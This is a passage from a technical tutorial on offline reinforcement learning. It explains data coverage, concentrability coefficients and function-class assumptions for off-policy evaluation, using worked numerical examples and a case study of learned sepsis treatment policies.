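where $0/0$ counts as 0 and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. This is the concentrability coefficient. Occupancies and shares both add up to 1, so $C_\pi$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the data match the policy's occupancy exactly. A pair that the policy never visits adds nothing, however rare it is in the log.

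The table again uses the case of the two-state example in which $x$ has reward 0 and leads to A, with occupancies of 0.69 for $(A,\text{go})$ and 0.31 for $(B,x)$. The pair $(A,\text{go})$ makes up 60 percent of the log, so its ratio is 1.15, and $x$ and $y$ share the rest. The table uses the wrong function from the earlier table that gives $(B,x)$ the value 5. This function satisfies the Bellman equation at the other two pairs and has a Bellman error of −0.32 at $(B,x)$.

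| Share of $x$ in the log | $C_\pi$ | Root mean square Bellman error on the log | Error in the policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 0.10 | −0.99 |
| 1% | 31 | 0.032 | −0.99 |
| 0.1% | 310 | 0.010 | −0.99 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | −0.99 |

The function is equally wrong in every row, but it fits the log better when $x$ is rarer. In the last row, no number of records would reveal the error. The data do not determine the policy's value there because the policy spends time at a pair that the data source never produces, which is exactly when $C_\pi$ is infinite. When $C_\pi$ is large but finite, the data source determines the value, but estimating it well takes many records.

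### From Bellman error on the data to error in the value

The following bound says how many. Let $\hat f$ be the function that BRM selects from a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates, $n$ the number of records and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible discounted sum of rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

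where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The derivation in Jiang and Xie has four steps.

1. Fitting makes the Bellman error small on the data. The plain BRM loss contains a noise term that depends on the candidate function. András Antos and colleagues proposed in 2008 to fit a second function to the same targets and subtract its loss. This removes the noise if the class contains $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for every candidate $f$, a condition called Bellman completeness. If the records are also independent draws from $\mu$, the selected function satisfies $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\epsilon_{\hat f}^2] \lesssim V_{\max}^2 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$. The logarithm appears because the estimated error has to be accurate for all candidates at once.
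2. By the telescoping identity, the error in the policy's value is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon_{\hat f}]$. This needs no assumption about the data.
3. An average is at most as large as the root mean square, so $|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon_{\hat f}]| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon_{\hat f}^2]}$. This needs no assumption either, but it ignores any cancellation between positive and negative errors.
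4. By the definition of $C_\pi$, the occupancy of each pair is at most $C_\pi$ times its share of the data. Hence $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon_{\hat f}^2] \le C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\epsilon_{\hat f}^2]$. Only this step uses coverage, and it gives nothing if $C_\pi$ is infinite.

For the function in the table, step 3 raises the error from 0.99 to 1.77. Step 4 doesn't change it, because all of the Bellman error is at the pair with the largest ratio.

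The number of records $n$ needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C_\pi$, so it is about 100 times larger when $x$ makes up 0.1 percent of the log than when it makes up 10 percent.

The bound's scaling is more useful than its absolute numbers. With 1,000 candidate functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula without its constant gives about 31 million records at $C_\pi = 3.1$. For comparison, suppose that $x$ brings a visit half the time and always leads to A, which leaves the occupancies unchanged, and that everything except the average reward of $x$ is known. An average over $k$ records of $x$ has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, and an error in that average changes the policy's value by $0.31/(1-\gamma) = 3.1$ times as much. A standard error of 0.1 in the value therefore takes about 240 records of $x$, which means a log of 2,400 records if $x$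 has a 10 percent share and 240,000 if it has 0.1 percent. These logs differ by a factor of 100, as they do under the bound, but both are far smaller than the bound requires, because the bound has to hold for every environment and every class of the given size.

Because $C_\pi$ is a maximum, a single pair that the policy rarely visits can also make it infinite. In the example, a missing pair with an occupancy of 0.001 would do this, although it could shift the policy's value by at most 0.1. Jiang and Xie note that the average of the squared ratio over the data can replace the maximum and is never larger. At a 10 percent share of $x$, the average is 1.8 and the maximum is 3.1. They also give versions that use the structure of the function class, which can be finite when $C_\pi$ is infinite.

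Published coefficients are not all comparable, because many older analyses use the largest ratio at any single time step instead of a ratio based on occupancy. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that the occupancy-based coefficient can be smaller by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, the policy is in B with probability 0.5 at its second step, so if $x$ makes up 10 percent of the data, the per-step ratio is 5. The corresponding FQE guarantee uses per-step coverage because FQE's rounds correspond to successive time steps.

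### Covering one policy and covering all of them

The coefficient depends on both the log and the policy. When $x$ makes up 10 percent of the log, the coefficient is 1.15 for the policy that takes $y$ and 3.1 for the policy that takes $x$.

All-policy coverage requires the coefficient to be small for every policy under consideration. An analyst who evaluates many candidates and picks the one with the highest estimate may need this, because a badly overestimated candidate could be picked. The requirement can be hard to meet even when finding a good policy should be easy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a single choice between two actions, where the data contain many records of the good one. The standard theory still requires records of the bad action, because some policy would choose it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement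 Learning* points out that an analyst with historical data usually cannot add such records.

Sometimes no log can cover all policies well. For example, suppose an environment is shaped like a tree, where each of $|A|$ actions leads to its own branch and every run ends after $H$ steps at one of $|A|^H$ leaves. The leaves' shares of the data add up to at most 1, so some leaf has a share of at most $1/|A|^H$. One policy always reaches that leaf, so its ratio at the last step is at least $|A|^H$. With two actions and 20 steps, this is more than a million, however the data are chosen.

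Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use such a tree to show that the difficulty is not a product of the definition. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one leaf that gives it slightly more often. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples proportional to $|A|^H$, even for a learner that collects its own data and can reach any leaf. Evaluating a given policy in the same tree is easy if the data contain enough runs along its path.

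Chen and Jiang also describe environments where the coefficient for covering all policies can be kept small. If a small number of hidden situations generates all the observations, some data distribution keeps the coefficient at or below the number of hidden situations times the number of actions. For example, if a robot's camera images depend only on which of 100 grid cells it occupies, and it has four actions, the bound is 400, however many different images there are.

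### Covering whole histories

Importance sampling requires the data to cover the policy's sequences of actions as well as its individual state-action pairs. If the target policy is at most $C_A$ times as likely as the behaviour policy to take any given action, the weight of a history of $H$ steps can be as large as $C_A^H$. The error bound for importance sampling has $C_A^H$ where the bound above has $C_\pi$. In the earlier coin-tossing example, with one state and two actions, $C_\pi$ is 2, but the coefficient for whole histories is $2^{20}$ after 20 steps.

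Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the coefficient for histories is always at least as large as the coefficient for state-action pairs. The probability that a policy visits a pair at a given step is the sum of the probabilities of all histories that include the pair at that step. A ratio of two such sums cannot be larger than the largest ratio between matching terms.

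Importance sampling needs neither a function class nor Bellman completeness, and it remains valid when the recorded state omits part of what the system's future depends on. It is also practical when the target policy stays close to the behaviour policy. If no action is more than 1.05 times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, the largest possible weight after 20 steps is about 2.7.

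### Why an analyst can seldom compute the coefficient

An analyst can count a pair's share of the log, but the occupancy depends on where the policy goes, including after pairs with few or no records. With a 0.1 percent share of $x$, the coefficient is 310 if $x$ leads back to A and 818 if $x$ keeps the member in B, and the analyst has only a handful of records of $x$ to tell which is true. So the estimate of $C_\pi$ is least reliable where coverage is poorest. Jiang and Xie conclude that the coefficient is generally inaccessible, except in problems with a single state, where it follows from the logged frequencies of the actions.

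The analyst can still bound the ratio for a rare pair. In the previous section, the average discount factor at the policy's first arrival at $(B,x)$ was 0.82, which depends only on the well-recorded pairs. The policy then spends at least one step at the pair and at most all of its remaining time. The occupancy therefore lies between $0.1 \times 0.82$ and 0.82, and with a 10 percent share of $x$ the ratio lies between 0.82 and 8.2, whatever the effect of $x$.

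Continuous actions, such as an infusion rate or the torque on a joint, cause a different problem. *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments* (2018) points out that if the logging rule draws its actions from a continuous distribution, a logged action has zero probability of exactly matching the one a deterministic policy would take. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) adds that the ratio of the two policies' probabilities then generally does not exist. A finite log almost never contains the pairs at which the Bellman equation needs the next value, so the log determines almost nothing by the strict test of the previous section.

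The usual remedy is to let a record count for nearby actions too, with a weight that falls with distance. A wide weighting biases the estimate by counting the outcomes of actions that the policy would not take, and a narrow one leaves few records. For example, suppose the logging rule set each motor of a robot uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and the analyst replaces the target policy's exact setting with a normal distribution around it with standard deviation 0.1. For each motor, the ratio of the normal density to the uniform density is about 8 at the centre. The simulated hopping robot in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) has three action dimensions, so the ratio would be $8^3$, or about 500. With six dimensions it would be about 260,000.

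### Four checks and what they miss

Since $C_\pi$ itself cannot be measured, Steier recommends estimating proxies for it before using a policy and, if the proxies look poor, waiting for more data. The checks below are ordered from the crudest to the one closest to the Bellman equation.

The simplest measure groups similar states and counts how often the log records the target policy's actions in each group. A coarse grouping can hide gaps in the data, because with a single group, an action recorded in any state counts as covered in every state. The grouping can also change the policy learned from the data, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) show in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They sorted the measurements of intensive-care patients into 100 clusters and learned a treatment policy from the clusters. When they repeated the clustering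 from four other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

The next step is to estimate how likely the logging rule was to take each action the target policy would take. If the rule was a program, the best source is the probability it used, provided someone recorded it. Clinicians leave no such record. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) estimated how likely doctors were to choose each of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, based on what other patients in similar states received. They then barred the learned policy from actions whose estimated probability fell below a threshold. They note that no standard for judging such an estimate is widely accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, theirs scored about 0.95 when all decisions were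 pooled, but only 0.77 to 0.81 when each treatment counted equally. This suggests the estimate is weaker for rare treatments, which are the ones that matter for coverage.

We also can't tell from action probabilities whether the log contains the states that the policy reaches. In the tree with two actions, a logging rule that tosses a coin gives each action probability 1/2 at every step but reaches any particular leaf only once in a million runs.

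For continuous actions, an analyst can measure coverage by the distance between the action the policy would take and the nearest action logged in a similar state. This distance depends on the units. In Sun and Tang's grouping, a difference of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute in a blood-pressure drug can separate a low dose from a medium one, while a difference of 10 millilitres of fluid rarely matters. Adding up raw differences would treat the fluid gap as larger. Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, learn the distance from the data, choosing it to minimise the error that the kernel approximation adds to the value updates. Even with a sensible distance, the nearest action may be the only one close by.

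The final check is the share of logged transitions for which the target policy's action in the next state fails the earlier checks. This measures how often the fitting target relies on a value the data do not support. In the running example without any $x$, a third of the old rule's transitions end in B, so the share is 33 percent.

A low share can still be misleading because it weights next states by how often the logging rule reached them. If A led to B only once in 100 steps and $\gamma$ were 0.99, about 1 percent of the logged transitions would have an unsupported next action. But if $x$ kept the member in B, the target policy would spend half of its discounted time there. The analyst should therefore also compute the average discount when the target policy first reaches a missing pair, counting every pair that fails the checks as missing. In this example it is 0.50.

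### Sepsis patients whom the data could not compare

Gottesman and colleagues examined a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their data came from 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For the sickest patients it tended to recommend minimal treatment, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data contained many bad outcomes after treatment and hardly any records of very sick patients left untreated. With so few of those records, the algorithm gave minimal treatment a better value than the treatments with a known death rate.

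Coverage of whole histories was also poor. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received the treatment the learned policy would have chosen at every step. These matched patients had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

The problem was hard to detect from the policies' estimated values. One importance-sampling method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because it counted only patients whom doctors had judged well enough to leave untreated. A fitted model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, on a scale where the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a death rate of zero corresponded to about 50.

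Sun and Tang's more recent study used the same hospital database and had the same problem. They report an effective sample size, which is the number of patients reduced according to how unequal their importance weights are. Across their selected policies it ranged from about 2 to 431, in a test set of roughly 2,760 patients. The policy with an effective sample size of 2 had an estimated value of 96.9, above the clinicians' 94.1. They set minimum sizes by hand when choosing policies, and say they lacked a standard criterion. A low effective sample size shows poor coverage of histories, so it does not by itself rule out an estimate based on the Bellman equation.

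The data can cover a more modest policy much better. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* reports effective sample sizes of 705 to 785 for policies that treat low blood pressure, compared with 1,000 for current practice. These policies make recommendations only where doctors appear to have several reasonable options for similar patients, so the log usually contains the treatments they recommend.

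## Assumptions about the value function that restore a single answer

When values are stored in a table, a state-action pair missing from the log leaves the policy's value undetermined because nothing ties that pair's entry to the others. In large problems, analysts seldom fit a table. They choose a function class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all weighted sums of a few features, and search it for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the log. With weighted sums, the same weights produce the values of recorded and unrecorded pairs, so records of one pair can determine the value of another.

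### One parameter for three pairs

In the two-state example, suppose that every candidate has the form $Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\,\theta$, where the feature $\phi$ is a known number for each pair and $\theta$ is the only unknown. The pair $(A,\text{go})$ has feature 1 and $(B,y)$ has feature 0.9. The log still contains no $x$, but the analyst has to give $(B,x)$ a feature too; call it $u$. The Bellman equations at the two observed pairs are

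$$\theta = 1 + 0.45\,\theta + 0.45\,u\,\theta, \qquad 0.9\,\theta = 0.9\,\theta.$$

The equation at $(B,y)$ holds for every $\theta$. The equation at $(A,\text{go})$ gives $\theta = 1/(0.55 - 0.45u)$. This is also the policy's value because $(A,\text{go})$ has feature 1.

| Feature of $(B,x)$ | Value of the policy | Value given to $(B,x)$ | Bellman error at both observed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
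| 0.2 | 2.17 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.90 | 6.21 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| 11/9 | no solution | – | never 0 at $(A,\text{go})$ |

The features 0.2, 0.9 and 1.2 each give exactly one answer. The answer 6.90 is correct if $x$ acts like $y$. The answer 2.17 is correct if a message gives no reward and brings a quiet member back to A with probability 1/36, because the true value of $(B,x)$ is then 0.2 times that of $(A,\text{go})$. Both environments produce the same log, so no amount of data from the old rule can show which feature is right.

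The answer 100 is impossible because no discounted sum here exceeds 10, so a range check will catch it. The check doesn't help for any $u$ between 0 and 1, because these features give every value from 1.82 to 10, the whole range that the log leaves open. The answer now depends on the choice of $u$ instead of the free number $z$. Small errors in $u$ also matter. If the right feature is 0.9, a feature of 0.85 gives a value of 5.97, and 0.95 gives 8.16.

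The logged data can still rule out some classes. If the analyst had given $(B,y)$ the feature 0.8, its equation would be $0.8\,\theta = 0.9\,\theta$. The only solution is $\theta = 0$, which violates the equation at $(A,\text{go})$. The data can therefore show that a feature at an observed pair is wrong, but they leave the feature of $x$ almost entirely unconstrained.

### The same argument with many features

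Let $\phi(s,a)$ now be a vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ a vector of $d$ weights. Assume that the true Q-function has the form $Q^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta^\pi$ at every pair, including the unobserved ones. Write $\phi$ for the features of a logged pair and $\phi'$ for those of the next pair, with the next action drawn from the target policy. The Bellman equation at a logged pair is then

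$$\phi^\top\theta^\pi = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi' \mid s,a]^\top\theta^\pi.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\phi$ and averaging over the data gives

$$\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi'^\top]\big)}_{A}\;\theta^\pi = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\phi\,r]}_{b}.$$

These are $d$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. If the matrix $A$ is invertible, they have exactly one solution, which is $\theta^\pi$ because $\theta^\pi$ satisfies them. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) replaces the expectations with averages from the log and solves the resulting system. A state-action pair missing from the log affects $A$ only through the features the analyst gave it.

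If two thirds of the records in the example come from $(A,\text{go})$, as they do under the old rule, then $A = \tfrac23(0.55 - 0.45u)$ and $b = \tfrac23$, and the factor $\tfrac23$ cancels in $b/A$. A tabular value function is the special case with one indicator feature per state-action pair. The row of $A$ for a missing pair is then all zeros, so $A$ has no inverse, just as in the earlier linear system with a missing row.

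When $A$ is close to having no inverse, small errors in the averages produce large errors in the answer. Jiang and Xie bound the error in the weights by the sampling errors in $A$ and $b$, divided by the smallest singular value of $A$, which is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. If the member stays in state A after 51 percent of the logged visits instead of 50, the estimate drops from 100 to 85 at $u = 1.2$, but only rises from 6.90 to 6.94 at $u = 0.9$.

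The singular value depends on the units of the features, since multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies $A$ by 100 without changing any fitted value. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by first rescaling the features by their covariance on the data. After rescaling, the singular value in the example is 0.10 for $u = 0.9$ and 0.33 for $u = 0.2$. If $x$ acts like $y$, the wrong feature therefore gives the better-behaved system.

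Perdomo and colleagues prove that LSTD converges to the true value as the data grow if the class contains $Q^\pi$ and both $A$ and the covariance $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ are invertible. FQE also requires the powers of the matrix $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi'^\top]$ to shrink toward zero, because each round multiplies the error in the weights by this matrix. In one of their examples, state $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, which leads back to itself. The states' features are 1 and 2, the rewards average zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 90 percent of the records come from $s_0$. Each round of FQE multiplies the error by about 1.52, while LSTD finds the correct weight of zero.

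They also show that any method that uses only averages like those in $A$ and $b$ needs $A$ to be invertible. If it is not, some non-zero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = 0$. Adding $v$ to the true weights and $(\phi - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'])^\top v$ to the expected reward of every pair gives a second environment, where the Bellman equation still holds but the values are different. This changes $b$ by $Av$, which is zero, so the two environments share every average that the method uses. The method therefore gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

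Using the records in more detail sometimes avoids this problem. Suppose the transitions are the same as in the last example, but the features are 1 and $2/\gamma$ and the rewards are such that the class contains the true values. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 33 percent of the records at $s_0$, the two states' contributions to $A$ cancel, so LSTD fails. But both states are in the log, so a table with a separate value for each state gives the right values.

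In other cases, assuming a linear value function does not restore a single answer. Suppose the log of the running example held only records of $(B,y)$. Its only equation would be $0.9\,\theta = 0.9\,\theta$, which holds for every $\theta$. Philip Amortila, Nan Jiang and Tengyang Xie used the same construction in 2020, with a state of feature $\gamma$ that leads to a state of feature 1 whose reward never appears in the log.

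### Covering directions instead of pairs

In ordinary regression, as Che notes, it is enough that the class contains the target function and that the data have feature coverage. Feature coverage means that the recorded features span every direction of the feature space, so that $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ has no eigenvalue near zero. The log with only $(B,y)$ has feature coverage, because the feature space is one-dimensional and the recorded feature is 0.9. The log still does not determine $\theta$, because the regression target also contains the unknown $\theta$.

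Jiang and Xie define measures of coverage that take this into account. In the error bound of the previous section, $C_\pi$ served to limit how much larger the squared Bellman error can be under the policy's occupancy than on the data. The fitted function comes from $\mathcal{F}$, so the limit only has to hold for functions in $\mathcal{F}$. This gives

$$C^{\text{sq}}_\pi = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon_f^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\epsilon_f^2]}, \qquad C^{\text{avg}}_\pi = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\epsilon_f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\epsilon_f^2]}.$$

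Either can replace $C_\pi$ in that bound. $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ averages Bellman errors before squaring, so positive and negative errors can cancel, as they do in the policy's value.

If $u = 0.9$ and $x$ acts like $y$, the Bellman error is $0.145\,\theta - 1$ at $(A,\text{go})$ and zero at both pairs in B for every $\theta$. Hence $C^{\text{sq}}_\pi$ is $0.69/0.67 = 1.03$ and $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ is 0.71, although $C_\pi$ is infinite. With $u = 0.2$ in the same environment, the fitted function has a Bellman error of −1.52 at $(B,x)$ and zero on the log, so both measures are infinite. An analyst who does not know what $x$ does cannot tell from the log whether the measures are finite.

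For a linear class, they become easier to read under Bellman completeness, which requires that $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ belong to the class whenever $f$ does. Every Bellman error is then a weighted sum of the features as well. Writing $\Sigma_\pi$ and $\Sigma_\mu$ for the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the policy and on the data, Jiang and Xie obtain

$$C^{\text{sq}}_\pi \le \max_{w} \frac{w^\top\Sigma_\pi w}{w^\top\Sigma_\mu w}, \qquad C^{\text{avg}}_\pi \le \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

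So $C^{\text{sq}}_\pi$ is finite if the data cover every direction that the policy visits, and $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ is finite if they cover the policy's average feature vector. Suppose the policy spends half its time at a pair with features $(1,1)$ and half at one with $(1,-1)$, while all records have features $(1,0)$. The data contain no information about the vertical direction, so $C^{\text{sq}}_\pi$ is infinite. But the policy's average feature vector is $(1,0)$, so errors in the vertical direction cancel and $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ is 1. The analyst gets a good estimate of the policy's value, but the estimates for the individual pairs may be badly wrong.

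The invertibility of $A$ is harder to interpret as a form of coverage. When the data come from the target policy's own long-run distribution, $A$ is invertible, and $1-\gamma$ controls how far it is from singular. Jiang and Xie describe the understanding of the condition in other cases as very limited. In their 2026 paper, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and Huang try to improve that understanding.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

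Realizability is the assumption that $Q^\pi$ belongs to the class. If it does, $Q^\pi$ is consistent with the log, since its Bellman error is zero at every state-action pair. But other functions in the class may fit the log equally well, and a fitting procedure may fail to find any of them.

Bellman completeness requires the function class to contain $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for every $f$ in the class. Each FQE round is a regression onto $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, where $f$ is the previous fit. If $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ lies outside the class, the round introduces an error that carries into the next round and that more data do not reduce. Perdomo and colleagues show that completeness and feature coverage together make linear FQE converge. BRM also needs completeness to remove the noise from its loss, as described earlier.

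The one-parameter class with $u = 0.9$ contains $Q^\pi$ if $x$ acts like $y$, but it isn't complete. The Bellman operator maps the zero function to the rewards, which are 1 at $(A,\text{go})$ and 0 at both pairs in B, and no multiple of $(1, 0.9, 0.9)$ equals that. A second class has two parameters, with $\theta_1$ as the value of $(A,\text{go})$ and $\theta_2$ as a value that $x$ and $y$ share. The operator updates them to $1 + 0.45\,\theta_1 + 0.45\,\theta_2$ and $0.9\,\theta_1$, so this class is complete if $x$ acts like $y$. The data cover both of its directions, and the unique answer is 6.90. If a message instead kept the member in B, $x$ and $y$ would need different updated values and the class would no longer be complete, although nothing would change on the observed pairs.

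Some environments guarantee completeness. In a linear MDP, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the transition probabilities have the form $P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$ for some vector $\psi(s')$. The expected next value of any function is then also a weighted sum of the features, because $\phi(s,a)$ factors out of the sum over $s'$. This strongly restricts how the environment behaves, and the restriction must also hold at the state-action pairs missing from the data.

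Che points out that enlarging the function class keeps realizability but can lose completeness, which makes the size of a network hard to choose. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, an analyst whose model fits poorly can try a bigger one. The class that contains only $Q^\pi$ is complete, since the Bellman operator leaves $Q^\pi$ unchanged. If the zero function is added, completeness requires the class to also contain the reward function, then the operator's result on that, and so on.

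FQE converges under realizability alone when the function class assigns one value to each group of state-action pairs. Regression on such a class averages the targets within each group. Averaging cannot increase the largest error, so each round still multiplies it by at most $\gamma$. Xie and Jiang used this in 2021 for BVFT, which chooses between two candidate functions when one of them is the true one. BVFT rounds both candidates' values to a grid and groups the pairs that agree on both rounded values. The functions that are constant on these groups then include both candidates, up to rounding. With values from 0 to 10 and a grid width of 0.5, there are at most about 400 groups, however many states the problem has.

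Let the candidates be the fitted functions for $u = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$. The first gives $x$ and $y$ the same value, 6.21, but the second gives them 0.43 and 1.96. The method therefore puts $x$ in a group of its own, which has no records, so it cannot choose between the candidates. The method's guarantee excludes such logs by requiring that the data include every pair and give enough weight to every state that can follow any pair.

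### How many records realizability can require

Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade studied linear classes that contain the Q-function of every policy, with data that have feature coverage. According to Che, they showed that any method may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to find a good policy, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ the number of steps. With 8 features and 20 steps, that is about a trillion records. Che attributes this to errors that grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ at each step.

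For an example of such growth, suppose that at every step the log covers $d$ pairs whose features are the $d$ unit vectors. Before the final step, each gives zero reward and leads to a pair at the next step that is missing from the log and whose features all equal $1/\sqrt d$. If the recorded pairs at some step all have value $v$, then every weight at that step is $v$, and the missing pair has value $d \times v/\sqrt d = \sqrt d\,v$. The recorded pairs one step earlier therefore also have value $\sqrt d\,v$. Over $H$ steps the value grows by a factor of $d^{H/2}$, so a difference of 1 at the start can come from a difference of $d^{-H/2}$ in the final reward. Detecting that difference in noisy rewards takes about $d^H$ records.

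With unlimited data this log would determine the value, because an analyst could fit the last step by ordinary regression and work backwards. The discounted example of Amortila, Jiang and Xie has no last step to start from, and even unlimited data do not determine the value there.

Andrea Zanette's 2021 lower bound assumes that the method receives the exact reward and transition probabilities at each recorded pair, and that the pairs come from the best distribution that could be fixed in advance for the whole family of problems. The method still needs exponentially many records, so noise and a careless choice of log do not explain the difficulty. Poor coverage of pairs could still be the cause. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that in Zanette's family no data distribution has a finite concentrability coefficient for all policies, and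 that feature coverage, the condition Wang and colleagues assume, is weaker than concentrability.

Foster and colleagues confirm Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture that realizability and a bounded concentrability coefficient are not enough together for sample-efficient learning. The environments they construct have two actions and a coefficient of at most 16 for every policy, and a class of two functions contains the Q-functions of all policies. Yet with fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ records, where $S$ is the number of states, any method learns a policy far from the best one in at least one of these environments. Foster and colleagues state the theorem for learning a policy and note that the construction extends to evaluating one.

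The difficulty arises because the data include states that no policy can reach, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. When there are many states, an analyst can't separate these records from the relevant ones. A simplified example illustrates the problem, though it would need a much larger function class than theirs. Suppose a policy's first action leads to a random state in a hidden half of a million states, after which the process ends well or badly. In one environment, states in the hidden half end well with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. In another environment, these probabilities are reversed. The log has 100 records of the first step and 100 of the second, and the second-step records start from states drawn from the full million. In either environment, about half of the second-step records end well. The analyst can tell the environments apart only if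 some state appears both as the result of a first step and as the start of a second, and the chance of any such match is about 1 percent.

A log collected by running policies contains only reachable states, but the problem remains in a weaker form because the data can give a lot of weight to states that are rarely reached at the step that matters. Foster and colleagues show that for such logs the required number of records grows with the number of states, or else exponentially in the coverage coefficient or in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

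Complete runs help more than separate transitions. Che describes a 2024 result that assumes a linear class containing every policy's Q-function and data covering every policy. If the log consists of complete runs, a number proportional to $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. The method, which is computationally inefficient, adds up several recorded rewards before it uses an estimated value, and it picks the number of steps so that the target lies in the class.

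### Full coverage without a restricted class

Chen and Qi (2022), in *On Well-posedness and Minimax Optimal Rates*, take the opposite route and make a strong assumption about the data instead of the class. States and actions are continuous, and the density of the data is at least $p_{\min} > 0$ at every possible pair. The densities of the data and of the policy's transitions are at most $p_{\max}$. They prove that every square-integrable function $Q$ then satisfies

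$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta_Q^2]} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\epsilon_Q^2]}.$$

The problem is now well-posed, meaning that a small Bellman error on the data implies a small value error on the data, an inference that fails when a state-action pair is missing.

The inequality also holds for finitely many pairs, with shares in place of densities and $p_{\max} = 1$. One wrong function from the previous section gives $(B,x)$ the value 5. When $x$ makes up 10 percent of the log, the factor is 32 and this function's root mean square Bellman error is 0.10, so the inequality limits its value error to 3.2, while the actual error is about 1. When the share is 0.1 percent, the factor is 316 and the Bellman error is 0.010, so the limit is still 3.2. If the log contains no $x$, the factor is infinite and the Bellman error is zero, so the inequality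 gives no limit.

Chen and Qi show that, under these conditions, the worst-case error in estimating a Q-function can fall as fast as in ordinary regression. For a function with $p$ smooth derivatives in $d$ variables, the root mean square error shrinks like $n^{-p/(2p+d)}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. With two derivatives and six variables the exponent is 0.2, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data. They add that relaxing full coverage requires assuming some structure for $Q^\pi$.

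### What the log can test

Large problems require some assumption that links pairs, because a log of continuous measurements almost never contains the same pair twice, and without such an assumption each record would bear only on its own pair. A linear class can also be useful when it only approximates $Q^\pi$. Perdomo and colleagues show that the error of LSTD is then at most a multiple of the approximation error. The multiple grows as the rescaled matrix gets closer to having no inverse. For example, let $u$ be 0.85 and let $x$ act like $y$. The best function in the class is within 0.19 of $Q^\pi$ at every pair, but the fitted answer, 5.97, is off by 0.93, about five times as much.

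Che's 2025 tutorial treats the conditions as a practical guide, advising analysts to check whether a network can represent its regression targets instead of tuning it endlessly, and to look for a different technique if it can't. This check is useful, but it covers only the recorded state-action pairs, while realizability, completeness and the approximation error also concern the missing ones.

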